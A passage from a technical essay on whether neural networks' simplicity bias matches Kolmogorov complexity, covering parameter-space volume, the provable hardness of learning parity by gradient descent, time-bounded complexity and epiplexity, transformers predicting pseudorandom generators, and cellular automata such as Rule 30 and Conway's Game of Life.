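| Parity | One line | 91 | 1 | 7 |
| Coin tosses | The whole table | roughly 145 | about 1 | about 3.5 |

One line of code can produce parity, but its Lempel–Ziv score is much of the way to that of a random truth table. Parity also has the highest possible sensitivity, so by that measure it is more complex than a random table.

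Tables of 128 bits are too short for safe comparisons of K, but the contrast in program length grows with the number of inputs, and Lempel–Ziv becomes better at detecting parity's regularity. Each extra input doubles parity's table but adds only about two words to the Lempel–Ziv dictionary, and with 20 inputs the score is about 780 for a table of a million answers. Lempel–Ziv therefore compresses parity in large tables, though it never compresses the digits of π, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. Measured by sensitivity, parity is the most complex function at every size.

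In the seven-bit experiments, volume fell as either measure rose, because the two mostly agree on the functions that random networks produce, so the experiments could not show which measure describes the bias. The measures disagree on parity, and the failures of training there are what we would expect from a bias toward low sensitivity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for the opposite view. Their networks generalised better than chance on some targets with the highest possible Lempel–Ziv scores, but not on truly random ones. They suggest that the bias captures a notion of complexity that, like Kolmogorov complexity, is stronger than Lempel–Ziv. But they made the non-random targets by drawing random weights for the same network, so any bias of the network would have shaped those targets and then helped the network learn them.

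### Short programs with small volumes

An upper bound on P(f) keeps complex functions rare without making simple functions common. When a universal computer is fed with coin tosses, a program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), so every function with a short program has a substantial probability. There is no such guarantee for a network with random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that a randomly drawn function usually lies near the upper bound, but this result does not cover simple functions that random draws almost never produce.

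The single unit from the 2019 theorem is an extreme case. It stays under the ceiling in the seven-bit experiments, but parity has a volume of exactly zero because no choice of its weights computes parity.

Deeper networks can compute parity, but they lack the loop that makes its program short. A program for parity goes through the bits one at a time and reuses the same instruction, so going from 7 bits to 700 hardly lengthens it. An ordinary feedforward network passes signals through its layers once and needs separate weights for each repetition. If random weights implement each repetition correctly with probability q, independently of the others, they implement all n correctly with probability qⁿ. The volume of parameter space that computes parity then shrinks exponentially with n, while the program stays about the same length.

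Copying a binary number from input to output raises the same difficulty. Suppose a network trains only on odd numbers, which all end in 1. The program "copy every bit" is shorter than "copy all but the last bit and then write 1". But in a fully connected network, each output bit has its own final weights, so learning to copy the other bits does not teach the network to copy the last one. Such networks do not reliably extend the rule to even numbers.

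This example comes from a defender of the volume account in an online debate about these papers. Critics had argued that the networks' preference is for smoothness, which helps a network fill gaps between training examples but not predict much else. The defender replied that a function with a large volume has a short description because most weights are free to vary, while a function with a small volume is complex because every weight must be set precisely. The second half of this reply is wrong, as another participant pointed out, because a function that is hard to specify through weights may have a short description of another kind. The defender agreed that some functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, such as copying and recognizing palindromes, have small volumes, but still considered Kolmogorov complexity relevant.

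The participants also disagreed about the evidence from small tables. A critic objected that turning continuous inputs into bits discards the distances between them, which smoothness depends on. Defenders answered that counting functions requires a finite set, and that a result that holds for several complexity measures probably holds for the right one too. The second argument works only if the measures agree on the functions at issue, and they disagree on parity.

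### Volume as a description length

Volume has its own connection to description length, which does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Since log₂(1/P(f)) is the length of a codeword for f, a function with a large volume has a short description in a code based on the network itself. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this to bound the error on new inputs. If P(U) is the probability that random weights fit all m training labels, then, with confidence 1 − δ, the average error ε of a learner that picks among fitting functions in proportion to their volumes satisfies

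−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

For 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, their bound on one network's error was 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to about 2,000 bits for labels that would take 10,000 bits to list one by one, so the network's code compresses these labels fivefold before any training. The calculation doesn't require the labels to have a short program in any other language. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to inputs unlike the training data, again for a learner that weighs solutions by volume.

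Gradient descent only approximates such a learner. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two on pictures of digits and clothing, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Blind sampling would almost never hit on weights that fit hundreds of examples. They instead used a method from statistical physics that flips a few weights at a time and steers towards rarely visited levels of accuracy, which lets it estimate how many settings reach each level. For their basic network and the digits, accuracy on new pictures was:

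| Training pictures | Typical weights that fit them | Weights found by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

In most of the comparisons, the advantage of gradient descent shrank as the data grew, which may explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about volume. But with 600 pictures, typical weights that fit the data still made more than twice as many errors as the trained ones. Volume therefore doesn't explain a substantial part of what training contributes, at least when data are scarce. One reason may be that two weight settings can compute the same function but have different gradients around them, so training can move towards one and not the other.

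A network that reapplies one layer can imitate any program, but Musat found that this looping is not enough to bring the network's code closer to Kolmogorov's when the weights are random. He considered ever larger looped networks whose weights come independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. If it grows without limit, networks with a small total weight size, the kind his theorem links to short programs, almost never occur. It is an open question whether the random networks in the second case still favour short programs in some other way.

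## Which short programs can gradient descent not learn?

Whether gradient descent can learn a parity over many bits depends on how strongly the gradient changes with the choice of bits the parity includes, which can be calculated exactly. Random weights almost never compute such a parity, but that doesn't determine whether gradient descent can learn it, because training moves the weights.

### The signal in the gradient

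Write each of the n input bits as +1 or −1, and let S be the set of bits that count. Their parity is the product

h(x) = ∏ xᵢ over all i in S,

and there are 2ⁿ possible sets, including the empty one. Let p(x) be the model's output and g(x) its gradient, a list of how much the output on x would change if each weight moved slightly. Let E stand for the average over all inputs. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its gradient is

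E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)].

The first term does not depend on which bits are in S, so all of the gradient's information about S is in the second term, a list of correlations between the parity and the components of g.

These correlations can't be large for many parities at once. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of a function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to the function's mean square. For example, the majority vote of three bits, ½(a + b + c − abc), has a correlation of ½ or −½ with four of the eight parities and zero with the rest, so the squares add up to 1.

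If the mean squared size of g is at most G², applying the theorem to each component and dividing by the number of parities gives

average over S of ‖E[h(x) g(x)]‖² ≤ G² / 2ⁿ.

This is the core of the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The proof assumes nothing about the model except that it has a gradient, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks.

For n = 30, the typical signal is G/√(2³⁰), or G/32,768. A computer can easily represent a number that small, but training has to estimate these averages from examples. With B random examples, the sampling error is around G/√B, which falls to the size of the signal only when B reaches about a billion. There are also about a billion candidate parities, and both numbers double with each extra bit.

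### Forty examples are enough

The data are not short of information. Write the bits as 0 and 1 instead, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Every example is then a linear equation,

s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ = y,

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a three-bit parity gives 1 for the input 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for 111. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. The first and third give s₃ = 1, the second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. So the first and third bits count. This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it to show that parity is learnable in polynomial time when the labels contain no errors. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the answer more than 99.9% of the time.

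In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network to tell whether a 13 × 13 grid of randomly colored black and white squares had an even or odd number of black squares. The network fitted its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have found the rule from about 180 pictures.

Gaussian elimination fails to learn parities if some labels are wrong. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) reports that the best known general method for learning noisy parities on n bits takes time 2^(O(n / log n)), and that researchers widely believe no efficient method exists. If a mechanism in nature computed a noisy parity over many unknown bits, no known method would learn it efficiently. The gap between gradient descent and other methods is clearest when the labels are exact.

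### Learners that see only averages

Elimination uses each example separately, whereas the calculation above concerned averages. In 1998, Michael Kearns introduced a formal model of learning from averages alone. A statistical query (SQ) learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. Instead of seeing examples, it receives some number within τ of the average of q over the data. The gradient of the average loss is a list of such averages, one for each weight.

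The SQ dimension measures how hard a class of functions is for these learners. Reyzin defines it as the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose correlations with each other are all at most 1/d in size. For the parities of n bits it is 2ⁿ. A learner whose tolerance is never below τ then needs at least

(dτ² − 1) / 2

queries to do noticeably better than guessing. The reason is again Parseval's theorem. If τ = 0.01, a query can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 parities, because the squares add up to at most 1. For all other parities, zero is a permissible reply. A reply of zero therefore eliminates at most 10,000 candidates out of a billion.

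At this tolerance, the bound is about 54,000 queries for 30 bits and 58 trillion for 60. The network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained on 30 bits has about 9,600 weights, and each step of gradient descent makes one query per weight. At 30 bits, where they stopped seeing any progress, the theorem therefore rules out success only within the first five steps. With 60 bits and a network twice as wide, it rules out success within a billion steps.

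Other short programs are hard for the same reason. Reyzin's examples include finite automata, machines that read symbols one at a time and whose only memory is their current state, one of a fixed number. For any parity of n bits, some automaton with 2n + 1 states computes it, so these automata as a class are at least as hard to learn as parity.

In *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) found hard-to-learn automata whose difficulty does not depend on a hidden parity. They built families of N! machines with N states, in which each input symbol either swaps two states or does nothing. With ten states, a family has about 3.6 million machines. After 300 random symbols, the probability that two of them end in the same state matches the one in ten expected by chance to within about two parts in ten million. The learner only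 has to predict the final state, but averages over random inputs hardly distinguish one machine from another. The construction needs a large alphabet, whose size grows at least as fast as N³ ln N.

### Which kinds of gradient descent this covers

The bound assumes that every reply may be wrong by up to τ in the way that most hinders learning. The rounding and sampling errors in real gradients are less harmful than that. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) replaces the worst-case error with random noise. It proves that gradient descent on the full average loss, with a little noise added at each step, can't learn a random parity in polynomial time. This holds for every network of polynomial size and every choice of starting weights. It also holds for SGD if the batches are large enough.

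Small batches are different because averaging removes the signal. Abbe and Sandon measure the squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. For parities it is 1/2ⁿ over all inputs, but about 1/m on a batch of m examples. On a single example it is 1, since two labels of ±1 are either equal or opposite. The gradient from one example therefore depends strongly on the target.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that when gradients are rounded to multiples of ρ, what SGD can learn depends on the batch size. If the batch is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than an SQ learner. If it is smaller than 1/(8ρ), SGD can simulate any method that learns from examples. For n = 30 and ρ = 0.001, the two thresholds are about 3.4 million and 125. With rounding to multiples of 2⁻²⁴, the lower threshold is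 about two million, so the SQ bound doesn't apply to batches of a few thousand examples.

Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that SGD can learn any targets that an efficient algorithm can learn, using one example at a time and a specially built network of polynomial size. The network's starting weights don't depend on the target. In the 2021 version of the result, the derivatives for some weights carry data from the batch, and parts of the network carry out the steps of the efficient algorithm. One can therefore build a network that learns parity by performing Gaussian elimination as SGD trains it.

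But in this construction the designer supplies the learning method, and gradient descent only executes it. The theorem shows that no lower bound can hold for every form of SGD on every network. It gives no reason to expect a standard network with random initial weights to learn elimination.

For standard networks, recent work has dropped the artificial noise. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, studied unmodified SGD on single examples. Some of their target functions take continuous inputs and rise and fall like a wave along one hidden direction, which makes them a continuous counterpart of parity. They proved that a two-layer network trained this way can't learn these functions from a number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs d.

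Their explanation is that noise dominates the updates, so the first-layer weights move almost at random. A random direction in d dimensions has an alignment of about 1/√d with the hidden direction, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, and the gradient stays uninformative until the alignment grows. The proof requires that rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. It leaves plain SGD on bits unresolved, and the evidence there is still experimental.

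### One fixed parity

Arguments that count candidates, including the SQ bound, can't explain why a network fails to learn the parity of all n bits. This parity is a single function, and a class with one member needs no data because a learner can just output that member. Perhaps the difficulty lies only in finding a secret set of bits.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, answered this objection for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They analyzed gradient descent with small random perturbations, starting from weights drawn from a bell curve. For any fixed parity over k bits, the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of that of a network that always outputs zero, unless the number of steps or the width is exponential in k.

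In the proof, a hidden unit's gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and the unit's on-off pattern, which is a weighted majority vote of the inputs. If all weights are equal, this correlation can be as large as about 1/√k for k bits, or roughly 1 in 10 for 100 bits. If the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, the average square of the correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), so for 100 bits the correlation is typically below 1 in 100,000. Training then amounts to a random walk that almost never reaches a region with a useful gradient.

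The constants in this theorem are large. With perturbations of size 1, 100,000 steps and a network just wide enough to express the parity, it applies only from slightly more than 2,000 bits upward. It also uses a simpler loss than squared error and doesn't cover SGD on single examples. So it shows that hardness doesn't require a secret, but it doesn't explain failures at 30 or 169 bits.

The exception for equal weights matters in practice. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) initializes each hidden weight to +1 or −1 at random. The sum that reaches a hidden unit is then n minus twice the number of places where the weights and the inputs differ. For given weights, whether that number is odd or even depends only on the parity of the input. One parity produces the sums n, n − 4, n − 8 and so on, and the other produces n − 2, n − 6 and so on. The output layer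 only has to separate these two sets of sums, and one step of full gradient descent is enough with on the order of n⁴ hidden units.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that the same kind of network, trained by noisy gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights, does no better than guessing in polynomial time. The target, its Kolmogorov complexity and the data are the same in both cases, and only the distribution of the starting weights differs.

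### Flat regions and local minima

A model can have difficulty learning parity even without poor local minima for training to get stuck in. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* for tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree multiplies together the signals it receives. These networks can compute parity, with each node combining two partial parities into one.

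Furman and colleagues proved that, for every target such a model can represent, a local minimum is also a global one if no smaller weights compute the same function. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves this condition if it holds at the start.

The obstacle they found instead is an extremely flat saddle point, where moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. A downward path exists, but its slope near the saddle point is almost zero. They did not show that training passes near this point, and ReLU networks may behave differently. Still, the result agrees with the gradient calculation, since in both cases the difficulty comes from a weak signal.

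### Parities over a few bits

Ordinary training can learn a parity that depends on only a small number k of the n input bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits, with inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits. With a suitable step size, every configuration learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(O(k)), which is close to the SQ limit, but the growth became steeper for larger inputs.

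During training, accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that this rise was not the result of a random search finally happening on a solution. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did.

For a hidden unit, the gradient of the weight on bit i is the correlation between the unit's on-off pattern and h(x)xᵢ, where h is the parity of the k relevant bits. Multiplying by xᵢ cancels bit i if it is relevant, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits, and otherwise adds it, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. On-off patterns usually correlate more with the smaller parity, so the weights on relevant bits get slightly larger gradients. When k is small, this difference is large enough to accumulate during training, long before the accuracy changes.

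For inputs of 30 bits, the difficulty compares with description length as follows:

| Bits that count | Possible sets | Bits needed to name the set | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 9 | Learns it |
| 4 | 27,405 | 15 | Learns it |
| 15 | 155 million | 27 | No progress in reasonable time |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | Depends on the starting weights |

The description lengths of the second and third rows differ by about 12 bits. The last row has the shortest description but is not the easiest to learn.

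### Data that reveal one bit at a time

The hardness results assume independent inputs in which every combination of bits is equally likely. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) takes the inputs from a random walk, so successive examples are similar. If two consecutive inputs differ in a single bit and the label changes, that bit must be part of the parity. For any fixed k, a two-layer ReLU network can learn any parity of k bits from such inputs in a number of steps proportional to n, using a loss that does not treat each example separately. In an experiment, SGD with the ordinary squared loss also learned a parity of five bits out of 50.

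Training on intermediate answers also helps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When each input contained enough pictures, training on the final answer alone made no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each picture, the networks needed only 2,500 steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) similarly has transformers work through the parity in intermediate steps.

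Abbe and Sandon argued in 2018 that everyday tasks rarely resemble parity, because partial knowledge helps with them. The objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to pick up some trace of the pixel's colour, and training can build on that. In a parity over many random bits, knowing all but one of the relevant bits still gives no better than even odds of getting the right answer.

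## Does the gap close once computing time is counted?

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a trained network has to produce each answer with a limited amount of computation. If slow programs counted as complex, program length and ease of learning might disagree less often. There are two standard ways to count time. One sets a limit:

Kᵗ(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.

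The other, which Leonid Levin introduced, charges for time. Liu and Pass, in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, define it, up to rounding, as

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t,

where the program p has length |p| and outputs x in t steps. The logarithm makes time cheap. A program that runs for a billion years at a billion steps a second pays only 85 bits for it.

Kt includes the logarithm of the running time because it measures how long a search through all programs would take to find a given one. Suppose someone runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^ℓ · t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t.

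Counting time changes very little for parity. A program that computes the parity of 30 bits reads the input once, which adds about 5 bits to Kt.

### Short programs whose output looks random

A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose number of steps stays below some fixed power of k) can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. The software library JAX, for example, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

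If a generator with 10,000 bits of code expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a K of at most about 10,256 bits, because the code and the seed together reproduce it. The code is also fast, and even a hundred million steps would add only 27 bits to Kt. The output is therefore simple by all of these measures. But someone who sees only the output has no known practical way to find the short program, since there are 2²⁵⁶ seeds to try.

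Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a pseudorandom generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. A network together with its training procedure is one such algorithm, as long as its size and training time stay polynomial. So no such network can learn to predict a secure generator, even though the generator's program is short and runs quickly.

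### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that does treat such output as random. It applies to a random variable X, such as a whole dataset. Consider all programs P that can compute the probability of any outcome, and draw samples, within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

This is Alice's two-part message with a time limit on the rule. The length of P* is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of X. It measures the structure that an observer with limited time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

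Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and the string 0101… has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure generator has time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 bits and epiplexity of at most a constant, apart from terms that are negligible for long seeds. In the example above, 256 bits of real randomness therefore look like nearly a million bits. The result depends on the seed being unknown, because if the output were one fixed string, P could contain the seed.

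Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of networks, in two ways. Prequential coding adds up how much worse the network predicted each example when it first met it than it would at the end of training:

Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is the i-th example, Pᵢ the network just before training on it and P_M the final network. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. It is close to zero if the loss never falls, and small if the loss drops at once.

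The other method, requential coding, trains a student network on examples that a teacher network generates. At each step, the sender transmits roughly the number of bits by which the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The total is the length of an explicit code for the student. The prequential estimate is not guaranteed to be the length of such a code, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, but it needs only an ordinary training run. It is typically several times larger than the requential total, though the two methods mostly rank datasets alike. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and that gradient descent could optimise directly.

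With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random.

### Three rules of equal length

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify any rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row, for three rules. (XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.)

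| Rule | New value of a cell | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of the left neighbour | Quickly reached the best possible loss; little entropy or epiplexity |
| 30 | Left XOR (centre OR right) | No progress; maximal entropy, no epiplexity |
| 54 | Centre XOR (left OR right) | Kept improving with more computation; moderate entropy, high epiplexity |

Rule 15 has a shortcut because 48 steps only shift the pattern by 48 places. But rules 30 and 54 differ only in which cell is outside the brackets in their formulas, so their programs have the same length and running time. Neither K nor Kt gives a reason to expect a network to make progress on one but not the other.

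Finzi and colleagues say that limited computation makes rule 30 intractable to predict, but the number of operations can't be the obstacle. Simulating the row takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, while their largest network had tens of millions of weights and used each of them for every cell it predicted. More plausibly, a network with at most nine blocks of layers can't carry out 48 successive updates in one pass, or training doesn't find weights that would do it. In other experiments, their transformers learned rule 30 over four and eight steps. Going from eight steps to 48 adds less than 3 bits to the time charge in Kt.

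In a further experiment, networks had to predict the last row of rule 54 after 64 steps. One group also had to output every fourth row along the way, so it had fewer steps to take at once. With little computation, this group did worse than networks that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain compute budget, it suddenly did better and its estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because its networks had learned the simple rule. The epiplexity of the direct networks had risen as their budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks were learning more and more moving patterns and collisions, a longer description than the rule but one that needs fewer steps.

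In chaotic systems, structure can remain learnable after the details become unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, three short equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape, and had it predict the state so far ahead that tiny initial differences had grown by a factor of e³⁰. Giving the model the starting state barely improved its predictions, but it still learned the butterfly shape.

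### The order of prediction

The Kolmogorov complexity of describing x and then y equals that of describing y and then x, up to a small term. A time limit breaks this symmetry. Suppose f is a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert, and let Y = f(X) for a random n-bit string X. Finzi and colleagues proved that the total time-bounded entropy is larger when one predicts Y first and then X from Y than in the opposite order, and that the difference exceeds any constant multiple of log n.

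Their experiments show a similar asymmetry. Over eight steps of rule 30, a transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the later row from the earlier one, but not in the reverse direction. When they hid h cells of the starting row and ran the rule for four steps on 32 cells, the loss still fell to its minimum of h bits, but the computation needed grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the network tries all 2ʰ ways to fill in the missing cells. Estimated epiplexity also rose with h. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards, so the networks had to learn more than how the data was generated.

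An easier task gave a similar pattern. Each sequence followed random transition probabilities between eight symbols, and the network saw only some of those probabilities in advance. Epiplexity was highest when the network had to use the given probabilities and work out the rest from the sequence.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Except at small compute budgets, the board-first order had higher entropy, meaning it was harder to predict, and higher epiplexity, meaning the models learned more from it. After further training on 50,000 examples, both sets of models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first models were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

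### Generators that networks can predict

Most everyday random number generators are not secure, and transformers can learn several of them. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last:

xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of a and c they had never seen, so the networks had to work out the rule from the sequence itself. With a fixed modulus, two layers were enough for 100% accuracy at m = 2³², given enough of the sequence. When the modulus was also new, the networks needed at least three layers, and Tao and colleagues tested them up to 2¹⁶.

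The weakness is in the low bits. With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, the sequence from 0 is

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9.

Even and odd numbers alternate, so the last bit repeats every two steps. The next bit repeats every four steps and the one after that every eight. Numbers eight places apart differ by 8, so anyone who looks back eight places can copy the last three of the four bits.

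Transformers learned to do this. Their attention mechanism, which selects earlier positions to draw on, reached back by the largest available power of two, and accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. When Tao and colleagues blocked all but the strongest of these links, the network could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones. For moduli that were not powers of two, networks used remainders by other prime factors in the same way. Networks also needed fewer numbers for moduli that were powers of 2 when the input was written in base 256, and fewer for powers of 3 when it was in base 243.

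This is a slow way to solve the problem. The networks needed sequences whose length grew roughly as the fourth root of m, but with a known modulus of this kind, three consecutive numbers are enough to determine a and c. In the example, 0, 3 and 2 differ by 3 and −1, so 3a must leave the same remainder as −1 when divided by m. This gives a = 5 and then c = 3.

Permuted congruential generators hide this pattern. They update an internal state with a linear congruential generator, mix the state's bits, and output only some of them. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained one network on several types of these generators with a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output. After 512 numbers from a new sequence, it predicted the next with over 90% accuracy. Networks trained on a single type were almost perfect after 128. Even when a generator output only the top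 bit of its state, a network was right 95% of the time by the 256th bit.

Accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two, so some of the periodic pattern survives the mixing, though Tao and Barkeshli did not work out exactly how. The networks also grouped numbers by the lengths of the runs of zeros in their binary form, which stay the same when the generator rotates the bits.

Specifying a seed and the permitted values of a and c takes 45 bits here, so six outputs contain roughly enough information to identify the sequence. The networks needed about ½√m outputs, which is 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state. The default generator in the numerical library NumPy has a 128-bit state, for which the same formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. Training also became harder as m grew. At m = 2²⁰, a network trained from random weights had only 4% accuracy at the 640th number after 75,000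 steps. Starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus removed this long stall.

Like the secure generators, these have short, fast programs. Networks can predict their output because it contains partial patterns, each of which improves predictions before the network has found the rest.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Everything above about secure generators depends on an unproved assumption. Secure generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on almost all inputs. As benwr (2026) writes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, there is basically no problem that anyone has proved hard in this sense. Such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which remains an open question. Liu and Pass showed earlier that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity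 is, in a mild sense, hard to compute on average. The evidence that rule 30 is one-way is weaker still, since it rests on failed attempts to invert it.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that a standard logic problem needs exponential time. None of the results here used that hypothesis. One-way functions may still exist, because the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not necessarily polynomial. A running time of 2^√n, for instance, would also refute the hypothesis and still outgrow every polynomial.

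On the public evidence, the assumption that some one-way function exists still stands, though particular ciphers look less certain. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, but each was a flaw in the construction and left the underlying assumption intact. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes a new quantum attack from Anthropic on two recent encryption standards. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic then prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency, but that, as far as he knows, nobody has cracked encryption.

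### The cost of finding the program

Parity has been proven hard for statistical query learners and for noisy gradient descent without any such assumption. This is also a different kind of hardness from that of a secure generator.

| | Short, fast program | Efficient method to find it from data | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential generator, known modulus | Yes | Yes, simple arithmetic | Learns it |
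| Parity of 15 hidden bits out of 30 | Yes | Yes, Gaussian elimination | Fails |
| Secure generator | Yes | None, if the assumption holds | Fails, if the assumption holds |

Kt would explain a failure to learn a function whose only short programs are very slow. Time-bounded entropy also explains failures on secure generators, where no efficient method can recover the program. Neither explains the failure to learn parity, which is quick to compute and which other methods can find quickly. At 30 bits, even a blind search on a laptop could check all 155 million choices of bits in about a minute, because a wrong choice fails after two examples on average.

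Limited memory doesn't explain it either. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples to learn the parity of n bits. But for 30 bits, n² is 900, and the network that failed at that size had about 9,600 weights.

For parity, the definition of epiplexity and estimates of it from training lead to different conclusions. By the definition, the labels have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy, since a short, fast program predicts them all. An estimate from training would class every label as random, because the loss would never fall. The conclusions differ because the estimates depend on gradient descent, while the definition concerns what an observer could extract in principle, "independently of how learning is actually carried out", as *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) puts it.

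Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the programs to models that a given optimiser can reach with a given architecture. Parity would then count as hard, but only because the restriction is already defined by what gradient descent can learn.

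## Can networks learn the rules of cellular automata?

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The rule is local, deterministic and known exactly, so it is easy to check whether a trained network has learned it.

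### How short the rule is

Let N be the number of live neighbours and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if not. The cell is alive at the next step exactly when 2N + c is 5, 6 or 7. A value of 5 means a live cell with two live neighbours, and 6 and 7 mean three live neighbours around a dead or a live cell. One quadratic therefore decides the outcome:

2 − (2N + c − 6)² > 0.

The left side is 1, 2 and 1 at the three values and −2 or lower everywhere else.

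A full table of the rule has 512 entries, one for each 3 × 3 patch. But the rule depends only on N and c, so 18 bits are enough to pick Life out of all such rules, which researchers call Life-like.

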